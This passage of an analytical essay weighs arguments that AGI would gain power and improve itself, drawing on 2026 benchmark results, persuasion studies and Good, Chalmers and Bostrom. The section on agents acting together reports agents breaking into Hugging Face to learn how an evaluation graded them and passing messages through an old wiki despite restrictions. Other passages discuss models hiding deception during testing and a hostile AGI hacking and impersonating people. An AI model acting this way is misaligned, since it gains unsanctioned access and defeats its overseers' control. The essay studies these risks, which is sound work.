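- **Training data.** Some skills depend on knowledge that people have never put into words, so there is little for a machine to learn from.
- **The starting system.** Flaws in the AI that begins the process could halt it before any of the other limits applied.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so neither the nature of intelligence nor a shortage of energy can keep every possible mind below the human level. But this doesn't show how capable the best neural network could be, or whether the available data is sufficient. Present methods might stall short of human ability at some skills even if a different design would not. That wouldn't refute claim A, but it could delay superhuman machines by decades.

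A ceiling could also lie well above the human level but far below the physical limit. Self-improvement might end with machines that outperform every human organisation but still make mistakes, and machines that started from different designs might end at different levels. Ord warns that people often assume self-improvement would continue until it produced a perfectly rational or all-knowing mind. Genewein and colleagues likewise think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, although they are most confident about large groups of AI systems working together.

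### The record in mathematics

AI systems have recently had their most striking successes in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents, running on an unreleased model, had solved at least 372 long-standing problems within weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI had posed 4,000 problems, and the average solution took as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. Only 127 of the solutions came with a formal proof, which a computer can check step by step. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) adds that most solutions came from a single prompt, and that three of the original 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, all from the group without formal proofs.

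On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can confirm that the code proves the theorem it states, but people still have to check that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis.

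A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics for Lean, and experts had already vetted its statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

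The achievement is shared between Alpöge and Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One of its techniques fails for whole numbers, and he says he found a substitute. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof. Claude evidently went beyond the expert directing it, but the case doesn't show what it would have done without him.

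Other announcements deserve more caution. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) also describes a study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The study found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the accompanying paper, so the code was not evidence that the paper's argument was correct. The study's lead author thinks the code does contain a valid solution, so the error is probably not fatal.

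Companies also choose which successes to announce. To get a fairer measure, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026 for *FrontierMath Erdős*. They gave five AI systems $300 worth of computing per problem and no human help, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four solved none.

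Solving two of the 68 problems beat the human record, because no human had solved any of them. A list of open problems leaves out everything people have solved, so a machine needs only one success to do better than humans on it. Such lists are therefore good for detecting superhuman results but bad for comparing overall skill. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) makes the suitably narrow claim that leading systems have become superhuman at *finding solutions* to open problems. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and develop ideas that others can use. In an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields Medal winners warned that the companies' approach risked closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

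### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. The player gets a simple turn-based game with no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule for each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

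ARC-AGI-3 scores a machine by comparing the number of actions it needs with the number needed by the second-best of ten first-time human players. If that player needs 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine scores 1%. In March, every leading model scored below 1% overall. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

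The two conditions differ in what the model can remember. Under the Standard harness, the software that normally connects a model to the games, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. Memory had mattered in July too, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test and 38.3% with settings similar to the Provider Adapter's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers such settings fair if they are available to all users and nobody developed them for the test.

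The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them alike. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with humans, since human players remember what they were just thinking. With the Provider Adapter, Astra was about as efficient as a good first-time player. It may have been more efficient than that, but the cap on scores would hide the difference. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

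High scores might partly reflect practice with this type of puzzle. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, almost four times the previous record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. When one game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having trained on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra also appeared months after the format became public, so the same doubt applies to its score until someone tests it on a different kind of game.

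### From checkable tasks to general ability

In both mathematics and ARC-AGI-3, a computer can check whether the machine has succeeded. Under these conditions, training can take a system beyond its human examples. The results are strong evidence that human ability is not a limit for machines on such tasks, but weaker evidence about work that nobody can check quickly.

Reliability on computer tasks raises a similar problem. The research organisation METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Ord compares this with the average time a machine runs before it fails. A system that makes one fatal error every 10 hours on average completes about 90% of one-hour tasks, and one that makes a fatal error every 1,000 hours completes about 99.9%. A hundredfold increase in the time between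 errors therefore raises the success rate on these tasks by about ten percentage points. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at tasks like those in the test, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity.

Tests of ordinary professional work would be more informative, but they don't always accompany the headline scores. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI, which defines AGI by economically valuable work, reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work.

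Many judgements that can't be checked when they are made can be checked eventually, as when a treaty collapses or a research programme produces nothing for twenty years. Machines could learn from such outcomes as people do, but the outcomes are few, come slowly and often have several possible explanations. In fields that depend on such judgements, machines may stay near the human level for a long time, even if nothing prevents them from eventually passing it.

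## Whether human-level ability would already mean greater power

Claim B is that AGI would have more power than humans even without exceeding any individual's capability. We can test this by imagining a machine exactly as able as a competent professional, with no special gift for science or strategy. If such a machine were powerful, its power would have to come from something other than superior ability, and the sources usually proposed all follow from its being software.

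### The advantages of software

Raising and training a surgeon takes about thirty years, and the next one takes just as long. A trained AI model is a file, so anyone who has it can run a second copy as soon as a computer is free, and can copy the best model available instead of an average one.

Software can also work fast. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, estimates that a model like GPT-3, released in 2020, could write a 300-word paragraph in about ten seconds, and compares this with a programmer who writes 300 lines of code in a day. Speed helps only where thinking is the slow part of the work, since a machine that designs a building in a minute still has to wait for the concrete to set. Software also doesn't get tired, so it can work all 168 hours in a week, more than four times the 40 or so that a full-time employee works.

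When a doctor learns from a mistake, colleagues elsewhere may never hear of it. With an AI system, developers can retrain the model on what one copy has learned and replace all the other copies with the improved version. Until they do, the copies can only leave one another notes, as people do. Copies can also coordinate more easily than people because they have the same training, exchange messages in seconds and don't compete for promotion. But somebody still has to divide the job into parts, and some jobs are hard to divide.

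The cost of running a model of a given ability tends to fall as chips and methods improve, while skilled wages tend to rise. In May 2026, Google claimed that a few dozen AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, had built an operating system for $916.92. They used 2.6 billion tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads and writes, at about 35 cents per million.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues their paper, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons to doubt the claim. The "single prompt" behind the project ran to thousands of lines, and Google did not define what counted as human help. Google also released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan still count the project as further evidence that teams of agents can work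 on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

Nintil argues that speed, perfect memory and superior planning would make a hostile AGI dangerous even if it could not improve itself, invent radically new technology or manipulate people better than the best con artist. This only partly supports claim B, because Nintil's AGI is already above the human level in some respects. It plans better than people do and has a far more accurate picture of the world in the areas that matter for gaining resources.

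### How many workers one cluster could run

The number of copies depends on computing power, and a standard rule of thumb gives a rough figure. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, a computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. During training, it also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

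operations to train the model ≈ 6 × N × D

operations to generate one token ≈ 2 × N

Suppose the developer finishes training and then uses the same cluster of computers to run the model. In the time that training took, the cluster can generate:

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

N cancels out, so the size of the model makes no difference. If the developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens over 90 days, the cluster can generate 30 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or about 3.9 million a second. A worker that produces ten tokens a second writes roughly 450 words a minute, much faster than people talk. At that rate, the cluster could run about 390,000 workers at once. Since they never stop, they would work as many hours as about 1.6 million full-time employees. The developer could instead run 39,000 workers at ten times the speed.

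A real cluster would fall well short of this. The rule counts only arithmetic, but a chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. The text each worker is working on also takes up memory. Many models write long hidden reasoning before they answer, and those tokens use computing power too. Suppose that memory delays reduce the total to a fifth, and that only one token in ten goes into the finished work. The cluster would then do the work of 7,700 of the original workers. Both factors are illustrative, but they show how easily the estimate could be fifty times too high.

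Unreliable workers would reduce it further, because a worker that makes a mistake in the morning may waste the rest of the day, and others have to spend time checking its work. Copies are also poor at checking one another. If each reviewer misses a certain kind of error 10% of the time, three independent reviewers would all miss it 0.1% of the time. Three copies with the same blind spot might all miss it about 10% of the time, so the second and third would add almost nothing.

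Numbers alone don't establish claim B. A developer may be able to run more copies if it has several clusters or if better methods make the model cheaper to run. But even 390,000 workers would be a tiny fraction of the world's workforce, and 7,700 is the staff of an ordinary large company. Governments tax and regulate companies of that size, and sometimes break them up.

### Billions of general intelligences

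About eight billion people already have human-level general intelligence, and most of them have little power. Employers can hire many of them for a few dollars an hour, but don't expect this to give them control of the world. Even a brilliant person may be unable to rent a flat without money, friends or identity papers.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay for AI Impacts, Grace (2022) argues that intelligence achieves little on its own. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that millions of people discovered and passed on, and from the banks, shops and communications that let strangers work together. A machine only as clever as one human should therefore do about as well alone as Alice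 did.

Grace applies the same reasoning to technology. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. She thinks people who expect one slightly superhuman machine to invent unbeatable weapons are confusing what a person can do with what a society can do.

A supporter of claim B can accept nearly all of this, because the argument concerns a single machine. If power comes from many minds that pool their discoveries, thousands of copies that learn from one another would have what Alice lacked. They would also start with much of what humanity has written down. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at using this shared knowledge and at coordinating. Her remaining reservations are that people acquire some knowledge only by living and working in a society,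 and that society decides who may use what it has built.

Grace also questions whether being somewhat cleverer brings control. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than their voters, and elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule over them. This is good evidence against the idea that a slightly superhuman mind would outwit everybody else. It is less relevant to claim B, which doesn't assume any advantage in intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 130 still has only one body and one working day, so we can't tell from earnings data what that person could do with a thousand copies of themselves.

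Corporations are a closer comparison. They combine the work of thousands of people, pursue their own goals and do things that no individual could, and Grace points out that people mostly manage to live with them. One difference is that a corporation's employees can resign, refuse an order or talk to a journalist, while copies of one model might all go along with the same plan. Grace expects this kind of reply and says that anyone who relies on such a difference has to include it in the argument. For claim B, that means giving reasons to think the copies would share aims of their own and act on them together.

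### Money, access and trust

The law does not let AI systems own property or vote, and their earnings go to whoever owns them. An AGI that earned its developer a billion dollars would have no more money than before. Grace adds that people have good reason to distrust a system whose values they cannot check. An employer might choose a person or a less capable program because either is more predictable.

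How much these barriers matter depends on the surroundings. Nintil observes that an AGI in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that one in seventeenth-century London would also be severely constrained. Today, people can rent computing power fairly anonymously and often deal with one another only through screens, so a system without a body could pass for a person. Nintil expects a hostile AGI to begin by hacking, bribing and impersonating people. Later it would have to give orders to humans and probably build robots. This route around the barriers is possible but long, and banks, employers or the police could notice something at every stage.

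People may voluntarily give an AGI access, so it might not need to break in. A system that handles a company's purchasing is useful only if it can spend the company's money. The owners keep their legal rights but give up some practical control each time they stop checking what the system buys.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to hand important work to AI systems slowly. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with more. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations can also give a system only the access it needs for its task, monitor what it does and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when something goes wrong.

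They do not want a person to approve every action. They argue that approval would either become a formality or put whoever requires it at a disadvantage against a less careful competitor. The worker estimate supports them. People read about 250 words a minute, so reading everything that 390,000 workers wrote would take nearly three million full-time staff. Oversight on that scale has to rely on samples, alarms and other AI systems, all of which fit the methods they recommend.

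These methods work only if good behaviour during testing predicts good behaviour afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem and think developers have the advantage, because developers can examine a system's internal workings and use AI to detect lies. Those who fear superintelligence reply that a sufficiently capable system could tell when it was being tested and wait. That reply is weaker for a human-level machine, since people often catch human liars. But an employer who wrongly trusts a model may have taken on 390,000 copies of the same fraudster rather than one.

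### People with AI tools

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing an AGI with unaided people, because people would have AI too. Grace gives the example of a system that produces pictures on its own, which would have been far faster than an artist in 2015 but hardly faster than an artist with the image generators of late 2022. If each new ability also becomes available as a tool, people may never fall far behind.

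Grace mentions some advantages that an independent agent might keep. There may be no tool that can do what the agent does. An agent can also fit every step to the final goal, while a tool has information only about its own part of the job. Finally, an agent uses its abilities more smoothly, much as someone who is good at mental arithmetic does arithmetic more often than someone who has to find a calculator. Grace thinks this last advantage matters mostly for quick, unimportant tasks, since people making a big financial decision will take a minute to find the calculator.

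One reply is that a team of people and machines can work only as fast as its people when it needs a human decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think speed is irrelevant to most work. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people remain in charge. Their argument seems right for court cases and planning applications. It is less convincing for a cyberattack, which could do its damage before anyone had read the first alert. Weapons may be another exception, and their analysis explicitly excludes military AI.

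In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter that their argument that organisations adopt AI slowly applies to its economic effects but not to misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. For misuse, they rely instead on defenders being able to keep up, for example by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own software first. They were writing about human attackers, but the same would be true of an AGI that pursued its own aims. Slow adoption would limit how much power people gave it, but would do little to stop it from taking more.

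### The persuasion experiments

People control money, votes and passwords, so a machine that could persuade them would need little else to gain power. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford have tested how persuasive current systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

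In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed the proposal by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with the effect of chatting with an AI about a neutral subject.

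| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters helped choose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

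The most informative result for claim B is that the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took 95 seconds. With them, it was about as persuasive as a well-prepared expert, so its advantage came from how much it could write and how fast.

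Writing more apparently made the AI more persuasive because it could make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

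Most of this influence did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who re-rated the policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. Repeated conversations might work better, but the experiments didn't test them.

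The setting also favoured the AI in some ways. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and they had agreed to a long written conversation. Outside a study, most people would leave the chat. Friends, doctors and experienced politicians might also be more persuasive than the strangers in these experiments, particularly in person.

The results leave Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion open, because it concerned getting people to act *against their own interests*. They had already objected that people often willingly give a small bonus to charity. But the results count against their more general view that skilled humans are close to the limit of persuasion, at least for short written conversations.

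Running many copies of an AI could matter more than its advantage in a single conversation. A typical canvasser in the third experiment had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, while the cluster in the worker estimate could in principle hold 390,000 at once. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is. They also point out that platforms can demand proof of identity and that people have limited attention, so an AI could have more copies available than people willing to listen.

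### Agents that acted together

Several incidents in 2026 are evidence about coordination among AI agents. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the best-known one in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). Hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In another case, agents used an old wiki to exchange messages despite restrictions on doing so.

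Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two authors say they have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Claim B doesn't depend on whether they did. Many agents worked together in ways their developer had tried to prevent, and so gained access that nobody had given them. This makes it harder to argue that AI systems will have only the power people choose to give them.

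Breaking into a company's computers is still far short of controlling money, equipment or institutions, and these agents were looking for information about a test. Agents that kept control of money or computers after people tried to take them back would be much stronger evidence for claim B.

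## The argument that AGI would design ever better successors

An AGI that can run as thousands of copies could assign some of them to AI research. Claim C is that these copies would produce a system better than themselves. Claim D is that each successor would do the same, and that this would continue quickly enough and long enough to produce systems far more capable than humans. Philosophers have mostly argued for the two claims together, but the arguments support C much better than D.

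### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The classic argument comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

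Chalmers fills in the steps. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something more intelligent than any machine people can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself, since people designed it. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to every later one.

This reasoning depends only on the word "better". It implies a series of improving machines, but not how large each improvement is or how long it takes. It establishes at most C, because each machine could be better than the last even if the improvements shrank towards nothing.

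Good's argument also starts with a machine that is already superintelligent. An AGI that only matches a skilled engineer is no better at designing machines than the people who built it, so the first step doesn't apply to it. Good had required less in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where the machine only had to be "good enough" to design a better one. That version is closer to claim C, but it leaves open how capable the machine must be.

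The mathematician John von Neumann had considered a similar question in the late 1940s. Machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. He proposed a critical level of complexity below which each machine makes a simpler one, and above which the process can become "explosive", with each machine making others more capable than itself. He never exactly defined this complexity, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

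Ordinary users can now have an AI system make a simpler one. For *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tested several, with some success. The new model was still far less capable than the system that trained it. This is unsurprising, because an ordinary user gets little computing power and a model's ability depends heavily on its size. Conitzer thinks it remains unclear whether an AI system could create a significantly more capable successor by itself.

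Zhang and colleagues suggest that the threshold for language models is introspection, the capacity of a system to simulate its own workings and direct changes at them. They find that current models have this capacity only in part. Their proposal suits a system that rewrites itself, but a system that designs successors may not need introspection. Engineers built today's models without fully understanding their own brains or the models. Chalmers made a similar point in reply to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who had argued that designing a greater intelligence requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers said that machine learning and artificial evolution may reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one.

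### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with three premises:

- Equivalence: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- Extension: if there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- Amplification: if there is AI above the human level, there will soon be superintelligence, which he defines as AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse.

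He allows centuries for the equivalence premise and decades for each of the other two. All three apply only if no defeater, such as a war or a ban, intervenes.

Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a physical machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate one. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human engineers should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the second argument. Even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, anyone who wonders about it must live on one where it did, so our own existence is doubtful evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers took this seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. The objection matters little here because claim C is about what would happen once AGI exists.

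The case for extension is that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible because, as Chalmers observes, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation might not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation of the same brain would be no more intelligent. Learning algorithms are more promising, since developers can usually improve the algorithm or train for longer.

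The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs only a small extension, enough to pass the human level. That extension is larger than "small" suggests, because it has to go from an average human to beyond the most intelligent one. Still, training has already taken AI systems past the best humans at chess and Go. To reject the premise, an opponent has to explain why the limit on what people can build would fall within the range of human ability. The lack of a good way to check a machine's answers might explain this for some kinds of work, but hardly for all.

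The extension premise doesn't specify who improves the method, so human engineering alone could make it true. Chalmers's argument, like Good's, requires machines to take over the design work only once they are above the human level. Neither argument therefore establishes what an AGI with only human-level ability could do.

### One AGI and ten thousand builders

A single human-level machine would contribute very little to AI research. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, guesses that about 10,000 talented people, not counting the chip industry, will have contributed to the first AGI. Half would work for the organisation that builds it, and half would contribute from outside through published papers, shared software and data. One more researcher of ordinary ability would increase this workforce by 0.01 percent.

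A machine can be better at designing AI than each of 10,000 researchers without being better than all of them together. Popular versions of Good's argument often leave this out, and say that an AI slightly better than "us" at designing AI could design one better than itself. Good's definition has the same gap, since it compares the machine with any one person, however clever.

The usual reply is that people can copy the machine. The essay starts from reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million users and estimates that a leading developer could run 140,000 human-level researchers at once. Because they would work day and night, concentrate better and communicate faster, they might do the work of a million people, a hundred times the original workforce of 10,000. The essay calls these numbers "very handwavy". But even the lowest figure in the earlier worker estimate, 7,700 workers who never stop,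 would work about three times as many hours as 10,000 full-time employees.

Copying an AGI helps design its successors only if the original can do AI research. For this argument, an AGI has to match professional AI researchers, which not every definition of AGI requires.

With an AGI at that level, the argument would not need to start from a superhuman machine, as Good's does. People would have built the AGI after building a series of slightly worse systems. If copies of the AGI can do all the work those people did, they should also be able to take the next step and build a slightly better system, even if none of them is more intelligent than the best human designer.

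This argument for claim C is stronger than Good's, but it depends on three conditions. The developer needs enough computing power to run both the copies and their experiments, and a further improvement must still be achievable. The copies must also be able to do every essential part of the work, or people will have to do the rest.

### The proportionality thesis

One better successor would still be far from superintelligence, so the amplification premise is supposed to get there by repetition. Chalmers considers the first machine that is more intelligent than its maker and calls the difference between them δ (delta). If that machine can make another that is ahead of it by at least δ, and each later machine can do the same, the steps will eventually add up to superintelligence. To make sure that they do, he suggests measuring δ as a ratio. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one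 before, it takes 49 generations to multiply intelligence by a hundred.

The argument assumes that each generation of machines improves on the last by the same proportion. This relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor can therefore design machines that are 10% more intelligent than those its predecessor could design. If the thesis fails, a gain of 10% might lead to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

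McDermott pointed out that steps that shrink in this way would reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definition of δ rules out shrinking steps. That is true, but any real series of machines might not fit the definition. He agrees that this issue is crucial. He wrote that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it.

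His main evidence for the thesis is a comparison between the mathematician Alan Turing and an average person. He argues that a relatively small difference in their ability to design things led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about later generations. Thorstad adds that intelligence differs from design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Turing's advantage in design ability may not have been small either, and the computer itself is a reason to think it was enormous. Finally, a self-improvement loop needs machines that are good designers, and it isn't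 obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

These objections defeat the example and leave the thesis with little support, though they don't show that it is false. Chalmers may be right that a more intelligent designer would find entirely new methods where a weaker one could only refine old ones, in which case the steps could grow. But it is just as easy to imagine intelligence rising faster than design ability. For example, someone who learns twice as fast as a colleague may still be no better at choosing which experiment to run.

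Zhang and colleagues use the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Weak self-improvement makes a system better at its tasks within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement also makes the system better at improving itself. The amplification premise needs the strong kind, which Zhang and colleagues say no deployed system has convincingly achieved.

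Chalmers suggests several weaker versions of the thesis. It could apply to only one type of system, and for only as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It also doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. Any ability will do if having more of it makes a system better at building systems with that ability. Programming is a plausible candidate.

An explosion in programming ability would matter most if other abilities improved with it. That isn't guaranteed, since good programmers are not always good diplomats. But Chalmers notes that a system may be able to create an ability it lacks, so a programmer with no talent for diplomacy might still build a machine that has it.

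Chalmers also has a fallback argument in case intelligence stops improving. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that human-level machines take over the research. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. In a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996, the doublings continue without end and speed becomes infinite within four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out. The argument also assumes that the research never has to wait for a factory or an experiment.

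But speed could make a great difference long before it reached a limit. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves as much in one second as the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years. It would be far more capable than any human, even if none of its individual thoughts were better than theirs.

### Bostrom's optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a version of the argument that allows for improvement to get harder. Thorstad summarises it as a fraction:

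rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, measured by the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. The formula is true almost by definition, but it is useful because it separates how much effort AI would add from how much harder the work would become, two questions that the proportionality thesis combines.

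Bostrom gives five reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Three are familiar ways to improve a system. Engineers could refine a simulated brain once the first one was running, give a system more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds all three plausible but sees no reason to think they would lead to superintelligence. A machine that absorbed the whole Library of Congress, for example, would gain knowledge that humanity already has, and that knowledge has not made humans superintelligent.

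Bostrom's other two reasons are more speculative. One is that a single clever idea in software might be all that is missing. The other is that progress might speed up once a system's general reasoning is good enough to drive its own improvement. Thorstad objects that these restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it. That is fair for the first reason, but the second at least describes a mechanism, though not how strong its effect would be.

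The two philosophers disagree most sharply about history. If a system twice as intelligent supplies twice as much design effort, and recalcitrance (the effort needed to gain each unit of intelligence) stays constant, growth is only steadily exponential, which could be slow. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs only half as much effort to gain the next unit. He supports this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He suggests that this, together with better software, roughly fits a doubling of capacity every 18 months without any great increase in human effort.

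Thorstad replies that companies kept Moore's law going by spending far more on people and equipment as the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. He adds that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

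He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. For chess and Go, the linear trend depends on the scale used to measure performance, as Ord's example of Elo ratings shows. Weather prediction is better evidence that performance lags behind computing power, although chaos limits how accurately anyone can forecast the weather.

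Thorstad is right about Moore's law, and without it Bostrom has little evidence that recalcitrance would fall. But progress can accelerate while recalcitrance rises, as long as effort rises faster. Chip companies increased their effort over four decades by hiring and spending more. If AI increased research effort a hundredfold within a few years and each improvement took five times as much effort, progress would be twenty times as fast. This assumes that all the extra effort is useful. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* doubts this, because a shortage of computing power would prevent the new researchers from testing all their ideas.

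### Surroundings and self-improving institutions

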